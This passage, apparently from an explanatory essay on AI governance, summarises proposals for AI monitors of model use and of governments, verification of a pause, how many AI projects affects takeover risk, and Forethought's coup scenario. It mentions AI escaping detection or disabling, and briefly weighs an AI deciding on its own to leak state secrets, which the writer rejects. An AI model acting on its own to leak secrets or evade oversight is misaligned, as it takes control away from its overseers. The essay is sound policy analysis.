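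One compromise is to let almost everyone use a powerful model but monitor how they use it. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would try an American model if the only risk was a refusal, but would hesitate if the attempt might expose the whole plan. AI monitors would read the conversations under strict rules about what they could report, and no human would have access to the data. This would protect privacy better than human inspectors, but a government that could change the rules might use the same monitors to find dissidents.

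A pause in AI development raises similar problems. Checking that everyone had stopped could require very intrusive inspections, and the current leaders might keep their position because nobody could catch up. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Barak was pleasantly surprised that Plan A combines a slowdown with open research and wide access.

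Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model implies that more AI projects would shorten the lag and make a single winner less likely. But they acknowledge that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AI, or to detect and disable it, so they are unsure whether adding projects would make people safer overall.

Other measures help whether the greater danger is misuse or concentrated power. Automatically repairing software flaws protects hospitals from criminals and would shorten the time a weaker AI needs to defend itself against a leader. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new viruses early would make biological attacks harder without limiting who can use a model. Barak also wants to spread AI's economic benefits widely, which would reduce inequality and the public anger that starts his example of a hot mess.

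Alignment research reduces the danger from misaligned AI whether there is one developer or many, but the plotters in Forethought's coup scenario also need a reliably obedient AI. Training AI to refuse to take part in a coup might help. Barak doubts this would be enough, because an AI working on one classified task may be unable to detect that the task is part of a coup, and he would not want AI to decide for itself when to leak state secrets.

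He would rather give strong AI to the courts, legislators and journalists who watch the government. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a person can. Because its operators can erase its memory afterwards, officials could also let it see secrets they would not show a human inspector. To prevent a coup, the monitor would have to answer to someone other than the people it was watching.
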